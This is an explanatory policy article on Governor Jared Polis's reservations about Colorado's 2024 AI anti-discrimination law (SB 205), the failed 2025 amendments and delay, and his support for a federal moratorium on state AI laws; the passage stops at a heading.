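# Jared Polis, the Colorado AI Act and the federal moratorium on state AI laws

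## What did Colorado's 2024 AI law require, and why did Polis sign it with reservations?

Jared Polis, a Democrat, has been governor of Colorado since January 2019. He built internet businesses during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and later served ten years in the US House of Representatives. On May 17, 2024, he signed Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act or SB 205, the first broad US state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence. The same day, he sent legislators a letter asking them to change it. Over the next two years, he pressed to delay the law and backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2026, he signed a narrower law, SB 189, which replaced SB 205 before it took effect.

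SB 205 dealt with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. This software often learns from records of past decisions, and if those decisions treated groups unequally, the software can do the same without anyone intending it. Civil rights law already applied to the decisions. But a rejected applicant may not know that a program played any part, so SB 205 put duties on the companies that make and use the software before anyone complained.

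### What the law required

Nearly every duty in the law applied to "high-risk" systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined these as AI systems that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that materially affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A "substantial factor" was any AI output that assisted in the decision and could change its outcome, so a company could not avoid the law by having an employee approve the program's recommendation. The definition excluded tools for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded a list of everyday technologies, such as spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

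The law distinguished developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, from deployers, who use a high-risk one. If a Denver employer buys a program to rank job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors someone because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

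The vendor would have had to give the employer documentation that described the program's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summarized the kinds of data used to train it, listed its limitations, and explained how the vendor had tested for discrimination and tried to reduce it. The vendor would also have had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the vendor learned that the program had caused discrimination, or probably had, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

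The law required more of the employer, which needed a risk management program reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The employer also had to complete an impact assessment and repeat it every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, measured performance, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk. The employer had to tell applicants before the decision that it was using an AI system. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give the main reasons, including how much the system had contributed and what data the system had used, and a chance to correct wrong personal data. The applicant could then appeal, to a human reviewer where technically feasible.

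Any company offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, whether or not the system was high-risk, had to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless that was obvious.

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 205. Individuals, such as rejected applicants, could not sue over a breach of the law, although they kept their existing civil rights claims. A company that met the law's listed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption. A company also had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, its own adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the law probably did not impose strict liability, under which a company would be liable for a discriminatory result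 however careful it had been. They work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that had helped lawmakers prepare bills of this kind.

The law's exemptions mattered as much as its duties in the arguments that followed. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. They still had to give applicants notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. Insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. The law did not require companies to disclose trade secrets.

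The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. Legislators later moved that date to June 30, 2026, which Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) gives as the effective date. SB 189 passed before then, and its provisions start on January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General.

### How it passed

The bill grew out of a multistate working group led by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut. Lawmakers from nearly thirty states met seven times, starting in the summer of 2023, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2024). Maroney and Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, then coordinated their drafts, hoping that matching laws in two states would become a template for others. Rodriguez filed SB 205 on April 10, 2024, and the legislature passed it on May 8, the last day of the session.

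In those four weeks, legislators dropped a section on general-purpose AI models and removed criminal justice remedies and "essential goods or services" from the list of consequential decisions. The House passed the bill 41–22, with about six Democrats opposed, and the Senate passed it 28–7, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* in The Sum & Substance. The Polis administration had been among those asking Rodriguez to turn the bill into a task force instead. He refused, but a companion bill, HB 1468, expanded an existing task force to study AI and bias.

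The Connecticut half of the plan had meanwhile failed. Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate on April 24, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Rodriguez had to either drop his own bill or go ahead alone.

Opponents thought the bill had moved too fast. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Polis on May 7 to ask for a veto, complaining that nobody had first analyzed where existing law fell short. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser (2025), made a similar criticism in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, telling legislators that the 2024 bill had moved quickly and would have benefited from more reflection and feedback.

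### Why Polis signed anyway

Some at the Capitol expected Polis to veto SB 205, but he signed it without a ceremony. The governor's news release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024), lists six bills he vetoed the same day.

Polis signed the law mostly because there was time to revise it before it took effect. Earlier in May he had told reporters that the distant start date left "ample time for any improvements," The Colorado Sun reported. In his signing letter he credited the sponsors' interest in preventing discrimination and called the guardrails, the long timeline and the limits in the final text "adequate for me to sign this legislation today," according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). He also hoped the law would further the conversation about AI, "especially at the national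 level," according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). His endorsement was lukewarm, and he signed on the understanding that legislators would finish the law later.

### The objection about intent

Polis's most specific complaint in the letter was that SB 205 regulated the results of using an AI system "regardless of intent," while anti-discrimination laws "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct." He asked legislators to reexamine SB 205's approach to intent before 2026.

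This is only partly right as a description of American law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, can forbid a hiring test that screens out a protected group even if the employer meant no harm. The employer has to show that the test relates to the job. Congress wrote the principle into the statute in 1991, and in 2015 the Court recognized a similar rule for housing under the Fair Housing Act. Lawyers use the term disparate impact for a practice that looks neutral but falls harder on a protected group without adequate justification. So if the Denver employer's program rejected women far more often than men, the employer could already have faced a claim in 2024 without proof of intent.

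SB 205 narrows the gap further because it covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Rice and colleagues read the definition as covering disparate impact, but they also suggest that "unlawful" may indicate an intent to clarify rather than expand existing civil rights law. If so, a disparity that an employer could justify under Title VII would not have been algorithmic discrimination either.

The libertarian Reason Foundation took the opposite view in *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers*. It argued that most discrimination cases in Colorado require proof of intent, and that SB 205 would let statistical patterns alone count as discrimination. This overlooks the word "unlawful" in SB 205's definition of algorithmic discrimination. But a court would still have had to decide whether SB 205 added anything in areas where existing law requires intent. Because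 of this uncertainty, business groups wanted the text changed. In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce published *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, which would have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing state or federal anti-discrimination law.

Limiting the law to intentional discrimination, as Polis asked, would also miss most of what worried the sponsors. It would cover a company that sets out to exclude a group, but a program has no motives, and an employer who buys one may not know that it disfavors anyone. Federal regulators and civil rights advocates were making much the same argument for keeping disparate impact in AI rules.

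SB 205's main innovation was its timing. Disparate-impact law mostly applies after someone loses out, brings a claim and shows a disparity. SB 205 required companies to look for disparities first and keep records of the search, and the attorney general could have acted against a company that failed to do so even if no one had yet been harmed. An early version in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* went further, defining algorithmic discrimination as a condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment. The final text required that unlawful treatment actually result, but the duty of care still covered foreseeable risks. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, expressed the worry better than the governor had. In a Colorado Newsline story that Route Fifty republished, he asked whether the state was shifting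 "from actual discrimination to the risk of discrimination before it happens."

### Compliance, innovation and the patchwork

Polis next objected to a "complex compliance regime" for "all developers and deployers" in the state, with exceptions for small deployers that he called narrow, as quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. "All" was too strong, since most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems. His point about small companies was better, because the 50-employee exemption covered only deployers. A five-person startup selling a hiring tool therefore faced the same documentation duties as a large vendor. In its free-market critique, *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, the R Street Institute expected small and open-source developers to suffer most and said the letter read more like a veto notice.

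The letter was vaguer about innovation. Polis was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on an industry he credited with critical technological advances. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, made a more concrete objection in a letter to him the day before he signed, The Colorado Sun reported. The association argued that applicants would not know whether discrimination had caused a rejection, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. It read the law correctly, since the right of appeal applied to every adverse consequential decision involving a high-risk system. Nobody could say in 2024 how many people would appeal or what the appeals would cost, and there is still no record to check because the law never took effect.

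His last objection was to states regulating AI individually. He wrote that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market," as transcribed in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*. (The Colorado Sun's version has "defer" instead of "deter"; both have "tamper.") Rodriguez and Maroney had tried to address this concern in advance by writing matching bills. After Lamont's veto threat, Colorado was acting alone, and Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet warned that it could remain isolated.

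Polis wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state laws like SB 205. He wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was work "better considered and applied by the federal government," which could limit varied compliance burdens and keep competition fair across states. Congress had passed no such law. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024) reports that he wanted Colorado's legislators to amend SB 205 if Congress did not preempt the states with what he called "a needed cohesive federal approach." The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as saying the amended law should fit "evidence based findings and recommendations."

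In the letter's passage on federal action, Polis asked Washington to take over the job of protecting consumers, rather than just stop the states and put nothing in their place. The difference became important in 2025, when he supported the moratorium and the Reason Foundation quoted the passage in discussing his position.

Business groups took Polis's reservations as a sign that he was an ally. A joint industry letter of May 24, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), thanked him for stating his concerns but said that the overwhelming majority of the signers' concerns remained unaddressed. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, had asked for consistent rules for discrimination online and offline, arguing that a law aimed only at AI ignored discrimination that didn't involve it. Workday, which sells human resources software, was an exception and congratulated the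 governor on signing.

### The opposite complaint

Consumer advocates found the same provisions too lenient. Matt Scherer, senior policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the bill's enforcement was "very weak." He thought the small-business exemption, which Polis called narrow, was "way too broad," and that companies could abuse the trade-secret exemption. Still, he said the bill was as good as he could have hoped for, because he believed it grew out of "model legislation written by an HR tech company." Workday, an HR software company, told the Sun that it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Both statements could be true, since Rodriguez had modeled his bill on Connecticut's.

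The text gives Scherer a good deal of support on enforcement. Only one office could bring cases under the law, the people harmed could not sue under it, and much of the evidence would have come from companies assessing themselves. SB 205 did not prescribe a particular test for bias. Rice and colleagues consider that useful flexibility, but note that civil society groups feared it would let companies declare their own systems fair. The reporters Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) had raised the problem in April, before the bill passed, in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*, which covered the first wave of state bills. Colorado's attorney general's office shared some of the concern and testified that SB 205 might not contain enough guardrails.

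Other advocates were more favorable but still had reservations. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, called the law "a step in the right direction" that would need aggressive enforcement to deter bad-faith readings, Pluribus News reported. By December 2024, a coalition of labor, consumer and civil rights groups had called SB 205 a "welcome step" in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). The groups urged policymakers to strengthen the law, starting by keeping its broad definition of covered systems and its notices to consumers.

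## Why did efforts to amend the law in 2025 end only in a delay?

On June 13, 2024, less than a month after signing SB 205, Polis published an open letter with Attorney General Weiser and Senator Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, promising to revise the law. They planned to narrow it to the highest-risk AI systems and to focus on the developers of those systems, sparing smaller companies that only use software containing AI. They also wanted to replace "proactive disclosure" with ordinary enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after a possible violation. A consumer's right of appeal would be a right to take the matter to the attorney general. They also said they were open to delaying the law to keep Colorado in step with other states.

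These changes would have removed much of what SB 205 added to existing law. An applicant rejected by the Denver employer's program would have complained to a state office instead of asking a person at the company to review the decision. Rodriguez signed the letter, but the bill he introduced the next spring kept much of the disclosure system he had agreed to replace.

### Senate Bill 25-318

Rodriguez chaired a task force that had little success finding a compromise before the 2025 session. He and Representative Brianna Titone, the Democrat who had sponsored SB 205 in the House, still introduced a bill on April 28, nine days before the session ended.

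The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of existing anti-discrimination law, much as business groups had proposed in December 2024. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care and moved most of the remaining duties to January 1, 2027. Notices to consumers would have started on May 1, 2026.

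SB 318 would have raised the 50-employee limit on SB 205's exemption for small deployers to 500 in January 2027, then lowered it to 250 in April 2028 and 100 a year later. Exempt companies would also no longer have had to offer appeals. Employers that used AI only to recruit outside candidates would have had a wider exemption, which would at first have covered companies of any size if they met certain conditions. Recently founded developers with little revenue or outside investment could have skipped some documentation if their systems made few consequential decisions.

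The bill would also have limited the requirements for a risk program, an impact assessment and an appeals process to systems that made decisions "without meaningful human involvement." So if a manager at the Denver employer seriously considered the program's recommendation and had the authority to overrule it, the employer could have skipped all three, even though SB 205 would have required them.

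Consumer advocates also got some of what they wanted. Applicants would have learned the program's name, who developed it and how it evaluated them, and impact assessments would have covered risks to labor and privacy rights in addition to discrimination. But rejected applicants could have appealed only if the decision was based on incorrect data or unlawful information, and not if someone else had already taken the last opening.

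Rodriguez brought the bill to a Senate committee on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness in support. The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, was neutral.

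Business groups had several complaints. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez now planned an amendment to start the law on April 14, 2026, but Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, wanted to wait until the end of that year. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association feared that banks would have to notify customers every time they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. She had some grounds for this fear, because the bill as introduced covered banking transactions and exempted anti-fraud tools only if they played no substantial part in a consequential decision.

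Weiser had different objections. In written testimony, he called the bill "inadequate" and suggested that deployers might simply disclose their use of AI, leaving any impact assessments to developers. He warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. If legislators could not fix the bill in the days left, he wanted them to delay the law by a year.

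Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the AFL-CIO, told the committee that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted" and that technology companies could not agree among themselves. Nobody can check the 90% figure, but the bill did make large concessions. Her second point has support from David Stauss, a privacy lawyer outside the unions, who thought the bill failed partly because developers and deployers disagreed about who should be responsible for a model after its release (interviewed in Andrews, 2025, *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*).

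During the hearing, Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was an improvement. She replied that her board would not have opposed the bill outright if it had thought so. He then asked the committee to kill his own bill, which it did by 5–2. The original law was therefore still due to apply to the industry from February 1, 2026.

### The attempt to force a delay

The decision seems to have surprised Polis. Later that day, he and Weiser sent legislators a letter asking them to delay SB 205 until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All six were Democrats, and Bennet and Weiser were running to succeed Polis. The six wrote that a pause would give businesses, consumer advocates and other states time to agree on a "balanced, future-ready framework."

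It was too late to pass a new bill, so on the night of May 6 Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, tried to add the delay to SB 322, a bill about the attorney general's office. Lindstedt said that school districts, businesses and universities had asked for more time, and that people could lose their jobs if legislators got the rules wrong, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Titone answered that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare. If they got more, she said, "they're going to try to repeal the law."

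The House had until midnight to give SB 322 preliminary approval. Members passed it on a voice vote after 11:30 p.m., but they still had to adopt a report confirming the vote. A motion to cut off further amendments failed 30–34. Titone talked about amendments to the report until 11:59, when the bill died (Colorado Politics, *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts*, 2025). Her amendment to delay the law only to April 14, 2026, had failed earlier that night.

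### Why AI was on a budget agenda

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national industry group, wrote to Polis on May 19 to thank him for seeking a delay and to ask that legislators vote on one in a special session. Polis called a special session that August, mainly because a federal tax law had left Colorado with a projected deficit of $783 million. Legislators in a special session can act only on subjects the governor names, and Polis included SB 205 in his August 6 order, *Call for the First Extraordinary Session of the Seventy-Fifth General Assembly* (2025). He wrote that the law would cost state agencies "near $5 million annually" and impose high costs on local governments and businesses.

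Even by his figure, the law accounted for less than one percent of the deficit. A better reason to act was that the next regular session would start on January 14, 2026, only 18 days before SB 205 was due to take effect. Polis asked for a simpler and cheaper law that still protected consumers, and suggested more time as an alternative. Rodriguez thought a few days in August were not enough to write such a law, and would have preferred to negotiate over the summer and vote early in 2026.

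Legislators introduced four competing bills:

- Rodriguez and Titone's SB25B-004 would have replaced SB 205 with a law centered on disclosure.
- HB25B-1008, from Lindstedt and Representative Michael Carter, would have repealed SB 205's standards, required companies to disclose when people were dealing with AI, and brought AI use under the state's anti-discrimination law.
- SB25B-008 would have repealed SB 205 and put "technology-neutral" language on discrimination in its place, according to Simon (2025), in *Colorado's AI Act*.
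- HB25B-1009 would have limited SB 205 to decisions about employment and public safety. Its sponsor, Representative Weinberg, had a committee drop it on the first day.

By August 22, Lindstedt and Carter had cut their bill down to a delay until October 2026. Titone proposed May 2026 instead, arguing that October left negotiators "too much slack" (Wilson, 2025, *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*). She was willing to accept a short delay, as she had been in the spring, but wanted the deadline close enough to keep companies negotiating.

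### The dispute over liability

Under Rodriguez's bill, SB25B-004, the vendor and the Denver employer could both have been liable if the employer's use of the program broke the law. SB 205 had mostly avoided this problem by giving each its own duties. According to the first version of the *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), by the legislature's nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff, the vendor would not have been liable for misuse that it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent, could not have foreseen or had specifically prohibited.

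Simon calls the arrangement joint and several liability, which generally means that either company can owe the whole sum, whatever its share of the blame. The case for it is that an employer usually cannot inspect the program it buys, and a vendor that never pays for discrimination has less reason to test for it. Vendors could reply that they do not control how customers use their products, so the exceptions mattered a great deal to them.

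On Sunday, August 24, Democratic leaders told colleagues they had the framework of a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability. Rodriguez had also dropped a requirement to give rejected applicants a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the system. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that consumer advocates and some technology companies supported the deal, but that by Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over liability.

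Rodriguez blamed the largest companies, telling the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability." The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short," according to Wilson's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* (2025). Simon, who supports SB 205, makes the companies look less unreasonable. He writes that Rodriguez removed the vendor protections during the Senate debate, then tried too late to save the deal by withdrawing the liability amendment.

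On Monday, Rodriguez replaced the text of SB25B-004 with a delay to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off the bill that night, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road." The House first voted for a delay to October 1, then accepted the Senate's date, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 29–3 and, on August 26, the House 48–14. All three senators and 12 of the 14 House members who voted no were Democrats. Polis signed the bill on August 28.

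### The evidence on cost and vagueness

Official estimates give only limited support to Polis's claim that SB 205 was expensive for the state. His order did not break down the figure of nearly $5 million. In 2024, legislative analysts had assigned no cost to state agencies because they assumed the law would not clearly apply to existing state computer systems. By 2025, more state software contained AI, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) found that agencies disagreed about what the law covered. The Judicial Department, which thought it covered software that assigns risk scores to people on probation, asked for seven full-time positions and received half of one position.

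In August, legislative analysts estimated that Rodriguez's proposed replacement for SB 205 would cost the state at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million a year after that, partly because it covered a broader class of software. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *SB25B-004 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2025) raised the first-year figure to $4.8 million after amendments. The replacement might therefore have cost the state more than SB 205, which Polis wanted to make less expensive. The delay that passed required no new spending.

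Estimates for everyone else are weaker. Carter, who also sits on the Aurora school board, said the district had warned him of a $1.5 million compliance cost. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, projected that Coloradans would lose more than $4.1 billion in disposable income. For human resources work alone, it projected 1,480 fewer jobs and $171 million less economic output in 2030. Nobody can now check these projections against actual spending.

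Business groups also said the law would drive companies away. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion piece that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce republished, cites a Chamber Foundation report linking SB 205's passage to a "tech-exodus." This is possible, since companies can change their plans before a law takes effect, but the Chamber had lobbied for changes to the law and its foundation is not a neutral source. It is clearer that Colorado was on its own, because governors in California and Virginia had vetoed similar bills.

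The complaint that SB 205 was vague is the best supported. State agencies could not agree on which of their own systems the law covered, and the attorney general, who would have enforced the law, called it "problematic."

### The case against delay

Consumer groups and unions argued that every month of delay left people subject to decisions they could not see or challenge. TechEquity Action's *A Call to Strengthen Colorado's AI Leadership in the Special Session* (2025), a letter to Polis from an advocacy group, cited research on bias in health care algorithms and résumé screening, and lawsuits over hiring and tenant-screening software. Those sources are good evidence that such systems can discriminate. The letter claimed that such systems were already in use across Colorado but gave no Colorado example. Two of its examples were lawsuits that ended in settlements, which suggests that existing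 law could address some of the harm. But people have to know about a program to sue over it, and SB 205's notices would have helped them find out.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Towards Justice made a more political argument against a delay in a joint brief to legislators. Andrews reports that they accused large technology companies and venture capital groups of moving the goalposts while lobbying Congress to block state AI laws for a decade. "Delaying implementation would reward these tactics," they wrote.

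More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records cited by Simon. This does not prove that lobbying caused the delay, since Weiser and the mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs also wanted changes. Simon thought the companies had gained little, because every duty in SB 205 survived and Rodriguez had already offered a three-month delay. Titone's warning in May proved more accurate, as legislators replaced the law before the new date arrived.

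## What did Polis support in the federal moratorium, and why did progressives object?

In May 2025, while Colorado's legislators were failing to amend or delay SB 205, Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on every state's AI laws. They put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives passed on May 22. Polis supported the idea, although his office wanted a moratorium shorter than the bill's ten years. Weiser and Titone, who had disagreed about delaying SB 205, both opposed the moratorium.

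### What the House bill would have blocked

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the House text. For ten years, no state or local government could have enforced any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making." The Denver employer's hiring program would have fit that definition, and a spreadsheet that ranked applicants by a formula might have fit it too.

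SB 205 would have remained law, but only the attorney general could enforce it, and the moratorium would have barred him from doing so. Trump signed the budget bill on July 4, 2025, so a ten-year ban would have lasted until July 2035. Job applicants could still have sued under federal civil rights law, but Colorado could not have required employers to tell them that a program had played a part in the decision.

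Under the moratorium, states could have kept enforcing criminal penalties and laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI, but SB 205 fit neither exception. The moratorium also seemed to exempt generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other tool that does the same job. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, relied on that exemption to argue that states could still use their privacy, consumer protection and fraud laws against AI companies.

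The wording makes that less certain. The text joined its conditions with "and," so on a literal reading, a general law qualified only if its primary purpose was also to remove obstacles to AI, and no ordinary fraud law has that purpose. A court might have avoided the problem by deciding that a fraud law does not regulate AI, but a state would probably have had to litigate to find out.

### How the Senate rewrote it, then removed it

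Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill can deal only with budget matters. The office of John Hickenlooper, one of Colorado's two Democratic senators, predicted in May that the Senate would remove the moratorium for this reason.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, describes the Senate text of June 5 as taking broadband subsidies away from states that regulated AI. On that reading, Colorado could have kept SB 205 by giving up the money.

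Alvarez (2025), of the liberal Center for American Progress, disagrees in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Alvarez writes that Cruz's first version mentioned the broadband money only in passing and would have bound every state, whether or not it took any. That version also dropped the House exception for criminal laws. Cruz tied the ban more closely to funding after the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns. The bill added $500 million for broadband, but Alvarez argues that the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk.

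Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn soon turned against it, saying that Congress should not block state protections before passing its own. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Both Colorado senators were in the majority, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

Opposition to the moratorium was less firm than the vote suggests. Alvarez, a critic of the moratorium, blames its defeat on bad drafting and the reconciliation rules, and does not think nearly every senator opposed restricting state AI laws. House Republican leaders were considering a new version by November, which supports that view.

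### What Polis endorsed

Colorado Public Radio reported in *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* that Polis backed a moratorium on all state AI laws, though his office would have preferred one shorter than ten years. His spokeswoman, Shelby Weiman, said in the article that he was "supportive of pre-empting state law for several years" so that Congress could write "a true 50-state solution."

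Polis's office gave the Reason Foundation a longer version of the same statement. It began by claiming that Polis "has said all along" that the best course was a strong national consumer protection policy overriding state law. The office added that a patchwork of state laws "would leave consumers worse off overall."

Later descriptions often leave out details of Polis's position. Langehennig's *Colorado is pumping the brakes on first-of-its-kind AI regulation* accurately says he supported "a federal pause" but doesn't give its length. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, is harsher and says he "publicly supported GOP efforts to pass a 10-year moratorium."

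EPIC has a case, because the House version of the moratorium was the only one when Polis's office spoke, and he was one of the few prominent Democrats who supported it. But EPIC's wording implies that he wanted ten years, when his office had said otherwise. The fairest description is that he supported the Republican effort but wanted a shorter pause. Both versions of the statement came from his office rather than from Polis in person. There is no sign that he took a position on the broadband condition or the five-year compromise, though he would presumably have preferred five years to ten.

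Polis expected Congress to work on a federal standard during the pause. A federal standard replaces the states' rules, so a rejected applicant has federal protections instead of state ones. A temporary suspension leaves the applicant with neither for a few years while Congress works on the standard. The House bill did not include a standard or require Congress to write one, and it would have suspended the states' rules until 2035 even if Congress did nothing.

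Polis's 2024 signing letter asked for a federal standard, and the R Street Institute described it that year as a petition for preemption. In 2025 his office still wanted a federal standard but added a temporary suspension of state AI laws as the way to reach it. In 2024 he had wanted Colorado to amend its own law if Congress failed to act. A year later, he was willing to stop Colorado from enforcing any such law before Congress had acted, which meant accepting more risk in the meantime.

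Polis may have supported the moratorium because SB 318 failed on May 5. The moratorium would have removed the February 2026 deadline that Colorado's legislators had just failed to move. Polis's office did not give this as a reason.

### The objections and the replies

Opponents mainly objected that the moratorium took away state protections without adding federal ones. Weiser and 39 other attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress to oppose it. Weiser said a ten-year ban would be "a huge mistake" when the country was only beginning to understand AI's benefits and harms. Alvarez pointed out that large language models had not existed ten years earlier. In *Stop AI Preemption*, a brief for the consumer group Public Citizen, Branch warned of "a decade of unregulated power" for large technology companies. "Unregulated" goes too far, because federal law would still have applied, but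 Branch was right that the ban extended to protections already in force.

Supporters answered that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). AEI counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, though most bills never become law. AEI's better example was privacy, where 19 states had passed separate laws since California's in 2018.

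The cost evidence is thinner. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a California measure similar to SB 205 but aimed at larger businesses. A large company can afford that, so the argument depends on the cost multiplying as more states write different rules. Alvarez accepts that small companies' worries "may not be baseless" but expects the largest companies to gain at least as much from a ban.

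Titone objected that Congress would lose the chance to learn from the states. She called the ten-year ban "crazy" and said states had to remain "the laboratories of democracy." The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) mentions two laws that support her argument: Tennessee's law against cloning musicians' voices with AI, the first of its kind, and Illinois's 2008 biometric data law, which led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook. It also gives the opposing argument that California's market is so large that its rules can bind people in other states who never voted for them.

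Republicans also raised these objections. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and 260 Republican state legislators signed a letter against it, along with 259 Democrats and one independent. Polis's support for the moratorium put him at odds with most Democrats and many Republicans.

The two sides also made opposite predictions about Congress. AEI argued that members of Congress could point to state laws as proof that someone was dealing with AI, and that a moratorium would take away "that escape hatch" and force them to act. Alvarez thinks conflict between the states pushes Congress to act. Her example is Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what users post. Congress passed it after courts disagreed about that liability in the 1990s.

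Nineteen state privacy laws have not produced a federal one, which counts against Alvarez's prediction. AEI's is also doubtful, because companies that had already escaped state rules would have less reason to want a federal law. The length of the ban matters a great deal. If state laws come back into force after three years, companies still have a reason to negotiate, but a ten-year ban delays their return until most of the people negotiating have left office. AEI itself preferred five years, and Polis's "several years" is easier to defend than the bill he was supporting.

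### Where other Colorado Democrats differed

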